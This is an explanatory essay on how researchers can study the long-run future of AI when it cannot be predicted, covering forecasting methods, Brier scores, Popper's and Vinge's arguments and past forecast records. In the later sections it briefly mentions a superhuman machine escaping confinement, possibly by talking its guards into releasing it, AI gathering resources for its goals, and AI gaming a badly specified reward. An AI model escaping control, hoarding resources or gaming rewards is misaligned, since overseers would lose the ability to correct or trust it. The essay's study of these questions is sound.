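# Researching the long-run future of AI when it cannot be predicted

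## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out what machines will be able to do decades from now, and what would happen to economies, governments and people if machines came to outperform humans at most work. These researchers include forecasters, economists, engineers and philosophers, and their methods include surveys of AI researchers, statistical trends, physical calculations and written scenarios. Their results often conflict. Part of the trouble is that people who argue about the far future tend to confuse whether anyone can predict the outcome with whether research can teach anything about it.

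A self-replicating space probe would land in another star system, build copies of itself from local material and launch them onward. How soon after AI takes over scientific research could somebody build one? The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has written that a population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. In response, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for working out how hard such machines are to build at a given level of AI.

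Researchers can study the physics, materials and machinery that a self-copying space probe would require without predicting when one will be built. That date also depends on when AI becomes good enough, who pays, what governments allow and whether anyone wants the probe. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the requirements. It starts from a fusion-powered design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, with a self-copying part that weighed 500 tons and took 500 years to reproduce. Because Freitas assumed so little new technology beyond basic AI, the paper takes 500 tons as an upper limit on the size of a workable replicator. Its own model, based on seeds and acorns, weighs 30 grams. The two figures differ by a factor of about 17 million, so the estimate is loose, but no step in it depends on a date.

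Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked how close engineers could come to building a self-replicating probe with existing or near-term technology. They estimated that a small probe could copy about 70% of its own mass. It would bring its microchips from Earth because the machines then available for printing electronics weighed more than 100 kilograms, the limit they had set for the whole spacecraft. They also named the immaturity of AI as the main obstacle to more ambitious probes, but that judgment was about the systems of 2020 and is now more out of date than the rest of the paper.

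The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability comes in degrees. If somebody can rule out even one scenario, or give reasons for preferring one set of probabilities to another, the future is to that extent predictable. Predictability also doesn't always decrease further into the future. We may not know where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but know that she will have reached her destination after five. Bostrom calls all of this predictability, but two terms are more useful. A question is *researchable* when inquiry can narrow, rank or rule out answers to it, even if it cannot single one out. It is *predictable* when somebody can say beforehand, with a probability worth acting on, what will happen by a given date. The probe question is researchable today but probably not predictable. The philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody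 can know today what science will discover only tomorrow applies mainly to prediction.

### Five kinds of finding

A *forecast* is a statement, preferably with a probability, about what will happen by a given date. For example, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports this figure. Language models mostly drafted the review, and the authors checked it.

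Findings about possibility concern what can exist, whether or not it ever does. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually reproduce anything that occurs in nature, under their own control. Human brains occur in nature, so they list AI among the technologies that humans could plausibly have within the next few millennia. Arguing that such a machine is possible requires no forecast. They concede that this is the easy part, and that estimating when, how or whether anyone will build a given machine is much harder.

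The engineer Eric Drexler developed a method for the easy part. *Exploratory engineering* means working out from known science whether and how a technology that does not yet exist could be built. Drexler described its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", a phrase quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*. He also predicted dates, apparently with less success. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, which is second-hand evidence, Drexler came last in a review of seven futurists' predictions from 1995, having expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026. A missed date is weak evidence, at best, about what physics permits.

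A *bound* is an upper or lower limit on a quantity, such as the mass of the memory that the probe's AI would need. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in a human brain. DNA stores roughly 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so a store as dense as DNA would hold one brain's worth in about a millionth of a gram. They allow a few grams for the AI and the probe's blueprints together. This upper limit is useful even if nobody can predict which AI design will succeed, because it holds even if the AI needs a million times as much data as a brain.

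Someone who makes a *conditional claim* states what would follow if some assumption held, without saying that it will hold. For example, economists have argued that AI that merely matched human abilities could push the growth of world output above 30% a year, and Epoch AI cites their argument with approval. One can accept this argument and still doubt that AI will match human abilities. The claim still involves some prediction, because no economy has ever run on such machines and the "then" half rests on a model of how such an economy would behave. Bostrom accordingly counts statements of the form "if x is done, y will result" as predictions.

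Conditional claims are easy to misread as predictions of a date. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors in 31 years and 85 days. They assume full automation, one square kilometre of solar panels to start with, and five years to process each batch of material and put it in orbit. The new collectors power further mining, so most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years. The 31 years start only when somebody lands the first panels, and the calculation doesn't predict when that will happen.

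Researchers can also find out which unknown matters most without making a prediction. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to systems well beyond it. The inputs include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes. The output is a range of takeoff speeds. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model's main contribution is to show that whether people expect a gradual or sudden transition depends largely on how fast they think automation will proceed. This approach requires trust in the model, because it cannot reveal the importance of a factor that Davidson left out.

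Planners seem to need some expectations about the future, but they don't need to know the year in which machines will overtake people. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz came close to saying that planners could do without forecasts altogether. They argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, attention to the present, a capacity to learn and resilient institutions, and that predictability is "irrelevant". Bostrom's reply, which seems right, was that every item on their list relies on prediction. Learning from experience, for example, helps only if the lessons will still apply.

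### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How useful a forecast is depends on the kind of ignorance behind it. The economist Frank Knight distinguished two kinds in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under *risk*, people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as when an insurer has records on a hundred thousand houses. Under *uncertainty*, they don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and can't be grouped with similar ones. A government that wonders whether automated research will set off an arms race faces uncertainty.

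Knight observed that people who face a unique case still turn their opinions into odds and act on them. He also noticed that even when events are too different to group, one can group a particular person's judgments about them, and the errors then partly cancel. Forecasting tournaments applied this observation decades later.

People who advise on long-lived decisions have since adopted a broader term, *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a situation, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Long-run AI questions involve all three problems. Researchers disagree about whether automated research would speed itself up or stall for lack of hardware and experiments. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the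 same organisations and with the same data, often end up with very different timelines. They add that a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently even when they accept the same forecast.

Knight's definition of uncertainty covered only cases where the probabilities are unknown. The wider definition matters because more data will not settle a disagreement about values, and a probability from one model is of little use to someone who rejects that model.

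### Calibration and the Brier score

Once questions are settled, one can check a forecaster's probabilities against what happened. *Calibration* is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or the probability may have been right and this was one of the 30% of cases in which the event doesn't occur.

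The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, gives each forecast a number. For yes-or-no events, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets it out as

BS = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the stated probability, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Some researchers sum over both outcomes, as *Calibration in Context* (2026) does, which doubles these figures to 0.18 and 0.98. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only when the formula is the same.

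Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. The average Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Forecasts of 90% or 50% for every event would both have scored 0.25, which is worse, so overconfidence and underconfidence are both penalized. Statisticians call such a score "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters worsen their expected score if they report anything other than their honest best estimate, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

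But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. The forecaster who said 70% ten times was perfectly calibrated but gave no help in telling the seven events that happened from the three that did not. Someone who gave 90% to those seven and 20% to the other three would have scored 0.019 instead of 0.21. Anyone could score 0.21 by always quoting the *base rate*, the frequency of the event in past cases, so a forecaster who cannot beat that score adds no information beyond the base rate.

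### AGI, superintelligence and the shortage of data

Most long-range claims about AI refer to one of two thresholds. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive work. Neither has an agreed test. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other researchers use "high-level machine intelligence". One version of this term requires only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human, while another requires that they beat humans at every task. An even stricter term, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", requires a system to be at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could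 meet that last definition without being superintelligent, because it could match the best people without far exceeding them.

These choices move the dates by decades. The survey that gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047 also asked when labour would be fully automated, and the median date was 2116. A forecast can also refer to the first system that has an ability, its widespread use, or its visible effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

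Progress in chess was much easier to measure. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues recount this forecast in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) and observe that nobody had a comparable metric for machine intelligence in general. That partly changed in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a measure covering ten cognitive domains, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. But the measure relies on one of several definitions of AGI, and people who use a different one need not accept its scores. Forecasting platforms run into the same problem when they write criteria precise enough to settle a question, because they often end up asking about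 something narrower and easier than what people wanted to know.

Even with a fixed definition, there would be little data. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. This is a pure case of Knight's uncertainty. A person who states a probability in 2026 for an event by 2050 may also wait 24 years for a single Brier score, and measuring calibration takes dozens. Asking many questions at once helps less if the answers all depend on whether AGI has arrived, because the forecasts will then tend to be right or wrong together. In 2020, the experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still listed a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

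## Arguments that the far future cannot be known, and what they leave open

The lack of resolved forecasts is a practical problem that time will partly solve. Some writers make the stronger claim that no one alive today can know certain facts about the future, however much data they collect. Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the belief that history moves through stages that social scientists can discover and predict. Popper called this belief *historicism* and had Marxism in mind as an example. In his account of the book's development, quoted in the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had the main arguments by 1935, but they showed only that historicism was "a poor method". He later found an argument that he thought refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", and he outlined it in the preface.

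### Popper's argument

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
4. It follows that there can be no theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, from which to derive historical predictions.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing an aim that nobody can achieve.

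The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found it convincing that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, but he admitted that this was not a logical proof. His proof was that no single predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results by scientific methods, because by the time it has the prediction it also has the result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge either. A much more powerful computer would not help, because the society that built it could not predict what the computer would find.

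Other philosophers have defended step 2 differently, and Virmajoki (2023), in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science*, separates two versions. In Alasdair MacIntyre's version, a person who predicts the invention of a radically new concept has to state the concept, and in doing so has already invented it. In *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, Virmajoki gives the example of somebody in 1901 who predicts general relativity. To say exactly what physicists would formulate, that person would have needed Einstein's field equations.

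Maurice Finocchiaro's version is about justification. If a theory implies a surprising fact, people who don't yet believe the fact don't have enough reason to believe the theory. They have enough reason once somebody observes the fact, but by then it is too late to predict it.

MacIntyre's version is hard to fault where the concept really is new. Anyone who could write down the design of the first superintelligent machine today would have done much of the work of building it. Finocchiaro's version is weaker, as the discovery of Neptune shows. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier used Newton's mechanics to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and calculated where an unseen planet had to be. Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found Neptune there. Adams and Leverrier had good reason to trust Newton's mechanics before anyone saw the planet, because much other evidence supported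 it. Counting their calculation as the discovery would make "nobody can predict a discovery" true by definition, and the claim would then tell us little about the future.

Step 3 also does not fully follow from step 2. If knowledge influences history, ignorance of future knowledge makes history unpredictable only to the extent of that influence, as Popper said in the preface. A planner thinking about the climate in 2100 cannot foresee what engineers will learn about batteries, carbon capture or fusion, and those discoveries will greatly affect carbon emissions. But she can still estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions would cause. AI is harder to predict than most subjects because the date and design of AGI depend directly on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

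Even so, one can sometimes predict the effect of a discovery without knowing what the discovery will be. Russell and Norvig, for example, forecast that a computer would win at chess before they knew how the winning program would work. Popper would not have counted this as a scientific prediction, because they made it by extending a trend, and a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He accepted, though, that observing trends can be useful in practice.

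Popper also allowed for *conditional* predictions. He argued that natural scientists mostly make statements of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". They can turn such a statement into an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, by observing that its conditions hold. Over long periods this works only for the few systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. Modern society is not one of them, but social scientists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

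Economists' conditional claims about an economy run by AI therefore have a form that Popper allowed. But they lack the support he had in mind, because they rest on untested models rather than on laws like those used to predict eclipses.

Rescher (2012) put the point more mildly in *The problem of future knowledge*, arguing that future knowledge is inscrutable today "in substantial measure", with facts about the past as the main exception. This leaves open how much of the future is inscrutable, and for which questions.

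### Mapping the futures of science

Virmajoki grants that the arguments against predicting science are strong, but thinks people have concluded too much from them. He asks how to decide which research programmes are worth pursuing. Paul Feyerabend had argued that this is difficult because people judge a research proposal by the theories they already accept, and successful research can overturn those theories. Galileo's programme now looks like one of the most worthwhile in history, yet it did not fit the accepted knowledge of his time. This seems to imply that we can tell only in retrospect which research was worth doing.

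Virmajoki first replies that this difficulty arises only if science will change radically. If present theories are solid, using them to judge the future is not self-defeating. Nobody knows how far science will change, but researchers can state different assumptions about it and work out what follows from each. For example, Armstrong and Sandberg's limits on a self-copying probe hold as long as present physics does, so a reader who expects a revolution in physics knows which assumption to reject.

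He also points out that the exact content of future discoveries is only one of the things worth knowing. Governments pay for expensive fusion experiments because the experiments have a good chance of showing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, which nobody can predict in advance. Similarly, a laboratory that trains a much larger AI model than before can expect to learn whether extra computing power still improves performance. Somebody does have to predict that the experiment will be informative, but Popper's argument doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't require predicting what the experiment will show.

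Virmajoki's last point is less convincing. Particular events depend on accidents and individual choices, so he recommends studying the contexts in which events might occur. He argues that people need to understand those contexts before they can understand the consequences of a decision, and that describing them "has little to do with prediction". An unranked collection of contexts may well challenge conventional thinking, which he takes to be one of the main aims of studying the future, but it doesn't narrow the possibilities. A government that can afford to prepare for only three of thirty contexts has to choose them partly by how likely each one is.

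### Vinge's limit on foresight

Popper's argument applies even when the predictors are as clever as the people who will make the discoveries. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered what happens when the predictors are less clever. He wrote that other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals.

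Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first. They could once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

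In the same essay, Vinge still made some predictions about the world after superhuman intelligence, including that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years might not produce one human insight. He thought the best guesses about the later world would come from considering strong superhumanity.

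Five years later the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas, and Vinge found that the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels of intelligence at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one as "very credible", that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. The concession is large because it makes research about the world after superintelligence difficult rather than pointless. Vinge himself wrote that thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death" if the transition is gradual.

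People often say that we would be to superhuman minds as insects are to us. In an email discussion, Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that insects cope with humans fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Insects don't understand human concepts such as mortgages, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that is right about what matters to them. People might likewise predict a few simple things about much greater minds. The comparison is too comforting in one respect, because insects acquired their instincts through natural selection over a very long time, and humans would have no such period of adjustment before they met the first superintelligence.

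In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof applies only to complete and exact prediction. A weak chess player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen without being as good as the grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance.

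### The chess reply

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, responds to this kind of worry under the title *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. It gives the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than any human. We would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it would beat us.

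A person can be sure of the result of a chess game but unsure of every move that leads to it, even though the moves determine the result. Her confidence comes from knowing how strong Stockfish is and what its goal is, not from adding up predictions about moves. She knows the rules of chess but cannot work out all their consequences, so when Stockfish makes a surprising move, she learns of a consequence she had missed.

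According to the book's website, the same holds for machines that act in the real world: the smarter they are, the harder it is to predict their actions, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This is a good answer to the view that a superior mind must be unpredictable in every respect, but it depends on several features of chess. The game has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. The opponent is also weaker, and if Stockfish played an equally strong program, a spectator could not predict the winner. Above all, everybody knows that Stockfish plays for checkmate, because its programmers built it to do that.

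If nobody knows the AI's goals, we can expect it to succeed but cannot say what success would look like. We can forecast only that if the AI pursues a certain outcome and nothing equally strong opposes it, that outcome will probably occur. Researchers have tried to predict more than this in two ways.

One approach is to predict an AI's means without knowing its ends. Many different goals require the same resources, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Yampolskiy quotes an illustration from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Suppose that people found a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that somebody intelligent had designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, one might expect a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal to gather energy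 and materials. But a forecaster has no finished machine to inspect. The forecaster also has to assume that the AI will pursue some goal steadily enough for the reasoning to apply, and calling it a superintelligence does not establish that.

The other way is to look at the people who build the superintelligence. Yampolskiy also quotes a comment on Vinge's claims in which Bostrom suggested that humans should be able to influence what the first superintelligences value, because humans will create them. A researcher could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to end up in a state that matches one of them. Predicting people and politics is difficult but, unlike predicting an alien mind, not impossible. The list is useful only if engineers can give a machine the values they intend, because otherwise the machine's goals may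 not be on it.

Bostrom also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. We can't predict the winner among equal players, as we can when one chess player is much stronger than the other, but we may be able to predict something about prices, trade and the use of resources.

### What a billion experts could do

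Epoch AI has proposed a way to learn something about superintelligence without modelling it. The proposal starts with a billion hypothetical AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If somebody could show that these AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could do it too.

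Let C(A) be the set of things that a group of AIs, A, could achieve. If group B is at least as capable as A at every relevant task, and has the same numbers, time and materials, then C(A) is contained in C(B). What the experts can do is therefore a lower bound on what more capable AIs can do. Economists use the same reasoning when they ask how fast the world economy would grow if AI merely matched human abilities.

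These conditions are easy to overlook. If each of the smarter AIs needed a thousand times as much computing power, data centres that could run a billion expert-level AIs could run only a million of the smarter ones, and the conclusion would no longer follow automatically. The comparison also fails if the new AIs are brilliant at mathematics but worse than human experts at planning laboratory work. Epoch AI mentions that superintelligence might be "spiky" in this way. An AI that was worse than people at important tasks wouldn't meet the definition of superintelligence, but it might still be what AI companies actually build.

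Somebody also has to show what the billion experts could do, and no one has ever managed a workforce like that. Exploratory engineering can supply part of the answer, but Popper's argument applies here too. If the best route to nanotechnology depends on a concept that nobody has thought of yet, engineers today cannot include that route in their calculations, so the lower bound will tend to be too low.

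Estimating what a billion human-level experts could do in five years doesn't set an upper bound on what AI could do. Even if those experts couldn't build nanotechnology in that time, smarter machines might. Epoch AI thinks a negative result would still be useful, because it would focus the debate on the specific abilities that AIs would need.

Researchers have to turn to physics for upper bounds. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in another comment that Yampolskiy quotes, called it "ridiculous" to say that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, and suggested that they could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A sceptic can answer that people in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits on what people would do in the twentieth,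 and ask why ours should be the first generation to have the true laws of nature.

That answer is stronger in some fields than in others. Physicists understand the molecular processes behind chemistry very well, so the limit on making gold probably holds. Nobody understands human psychology nearly as well, so a claim that no machine could talk its guards into releasing it deserves much less trust.

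We can't infer from these bounds what the machines would choose to do. As Bostrom notes, having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation about Mercury, for instance, doesn't show that any AI or government would want to dismantle the planet. The chess reply and the lower-bound argument are useful together, because the first starts from a goal and the second estimates the power to pursue it, but we can't use either to work out what the goal would be.

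### Probabilities without data

Some critics of long-range forecasting object to the probabilities themselves. They argue that there are endlessly many possible futures and that nobody has a principled way to spread probability over them. Data would help us choose between different ways of doing this, but without data, they say, someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe has only expressed a guess as a number.

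A bent coin shows why this objection has force. Suppose one person begins as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so she puts the chance of heads at 50%. Another begins as if he had seen nine heads and one tail, so he puts it at 90%. They are 40 percentage points apart, and neither can show that the other is wrong. They then toss the coin 100 times and get 30 heads. Her estimate is now 31/102, or about 30%, and his is 39/110, or about 35%, so the tosses have nearly settled their disagreement. People estimating the first arrival of AGI are in the position these two were in before the tosses, because they have no past cases to learn from.

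But there are infinitely many ways to begin with the coin as well, so the lack of a uniquely correct starting point is not specific to the far future. How well we can predict an event depends on how much evidence we have about it, and that doesn't depend only on how far away the event is. Physicists can be nearly certain that the sun will still exist in a thousand years, while nobody can say as confidently which company will have the best AI model in three years. Both questions get harder to answer the further ahead we look, but at very different rates.

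The critics answer that astronomy is a special case, for the reasons Popper gave, but many cases fall between astronomy and complete unpredictability. Researchers can estimate some effects of six degrees of global warming, which nobody has observed, from physics and from the warming that has already happened. Nobody has observed superintelligence either, but there are decades of data on the price of computing power, and engineers have seen AI systems go wrong in specific ways, such as by learning to pursue a badly specified reward. This evidence is thinner than the climate evidence and its relevance is more doubtful, but it would be odd to dismiss it entirely.

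The objection therefore seems right about a bare number when no evidence bears on the question, but wrong as a general rule against long-range probabilities. Researchers can measure how fast accuracy declines over longer horizons, as Philip Tetlock and colleagues did with forecasts of up to 25 years.

### How to read the history of technology

If evidence about AGI is indirect, people have to decide which parts of the past are relevant to it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over transformative AI is mostly about this decision. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect continued development to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", a more mixed group who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but get different answers,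 while strong skeptics think such predictions are not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited an estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, over what period it is reasonable to make technological predictions, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They hold that no answer to these questions can be proved scientifically, and that knowing how current AI systems work does not settle them.

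The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the future of technological progress. Both accept that individual technologies follow *S-curves*, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil thinks each technology gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve, and that we are somewhere near the middle of it. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so the two can look at the same data and disagree about what comes next.

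Both ways of reading history have produced wrong forecasts. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but the figure in the United States is now about 92%.

These failures also suggest that evidence can bear on the dispute. Modis made a claim about internet use that anyone can check, and it turned out to be wrong. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an economic study estimating that research productivity halves about every 13 years because ideas are getting harder to find. A skeptic can read this as a sign of coming stagnation, while a transformationalist can reply that it describes human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, and that AI researchers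 could multiply fast enough to compensate. Economists can investigate how many additional researchers it would take to offset the decline, and their work can narrow the range of answers without proving one.

Fisher and Severini are also too quick to make belief in transformative AI depend on past exponential progress. The lower-bound argument, for example, is about what would follow if AIs had certain abilities, so it would be unaffected if Kurzweil's curves were all wrong. Their view is more persuasive about dates, because anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive has to assume that some past pattern will continue.

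Predictions about AI, unlike those in astronomy, can affect whether the predicted event happens. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, and AGI may then arrive largely because enough of them believed it would. Popper called this influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so helped to fulfil it.

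## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Defenders and critics of long-range forecasting tend to cite individual predictions that came true or failed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence of how accurate forecasts are when they look at least ten years ahead. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of such forecasts, considered scoring some collections himself, and paid the researchers behind one of the more transparent studies to do a follow-up. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of this work.

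The ideal test of long-range forecasting would be to have many people forecast many things by different methods, then wait to see how accurate they were. This would take ten years or more, so researchers who want an answer sooner have to use forecasts that people had already made for other purposes.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964, for example, was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet arguably met that description in time if wide access means access for thousands of people, but the forecast was much too early if it means access for billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

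Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A forecaster in 1967 expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser paid found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Another forecaster expected 400 cities to have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers found figures only for other years.

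Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Many gave no indication, and others used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

A high score may only mean that the questions were easy. A person who forecasts that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years will be right, but that doesn't show any skill. To judge how hard a forecast was, researchers need something to compare it with, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight-line extension of the earlier trend, but they seldom have either.

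Muehlhauser also doubted that most forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check them. When one group of forecasters did better than another, researchers usually couldn't tell why, because a group that used a formal method might also have been better informed or had easier questions. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to methods, but the old studies didn't do this.

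His last worry was that evidence about some forecasts might not apply to others. Even if researchers had excellent data on how well people forecast elections and economic growth, a funder deciding whether to support a new field of science would still have to guess how far those data applied to its own forecasts, many of which are about things that have never happened.

Open Philanthropy responded by scoring its own predictions, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results. By March 2022, its staff had made 2,850 predictions about the grants they recommended and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, but Prieto suggests that staff may have made long-range predictions only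 about things that looked predictable. The evidence is also limited because staff usually graded their own predictions, and only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead.

### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of the list by eight experts from a range of scientific fields. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

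About 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation for months or years and to mining with nuclear explosives. They disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

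Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser found it hard to believe that they expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true. But they also listed 25 "less likely" developments, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%.

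A 90% chance for each of the hundred innovations would have given a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. The forecasts may still have been quite a good list of things worth thinking about in 1967, but nobody asked other experts at the time how likely they thought the same innovations were.

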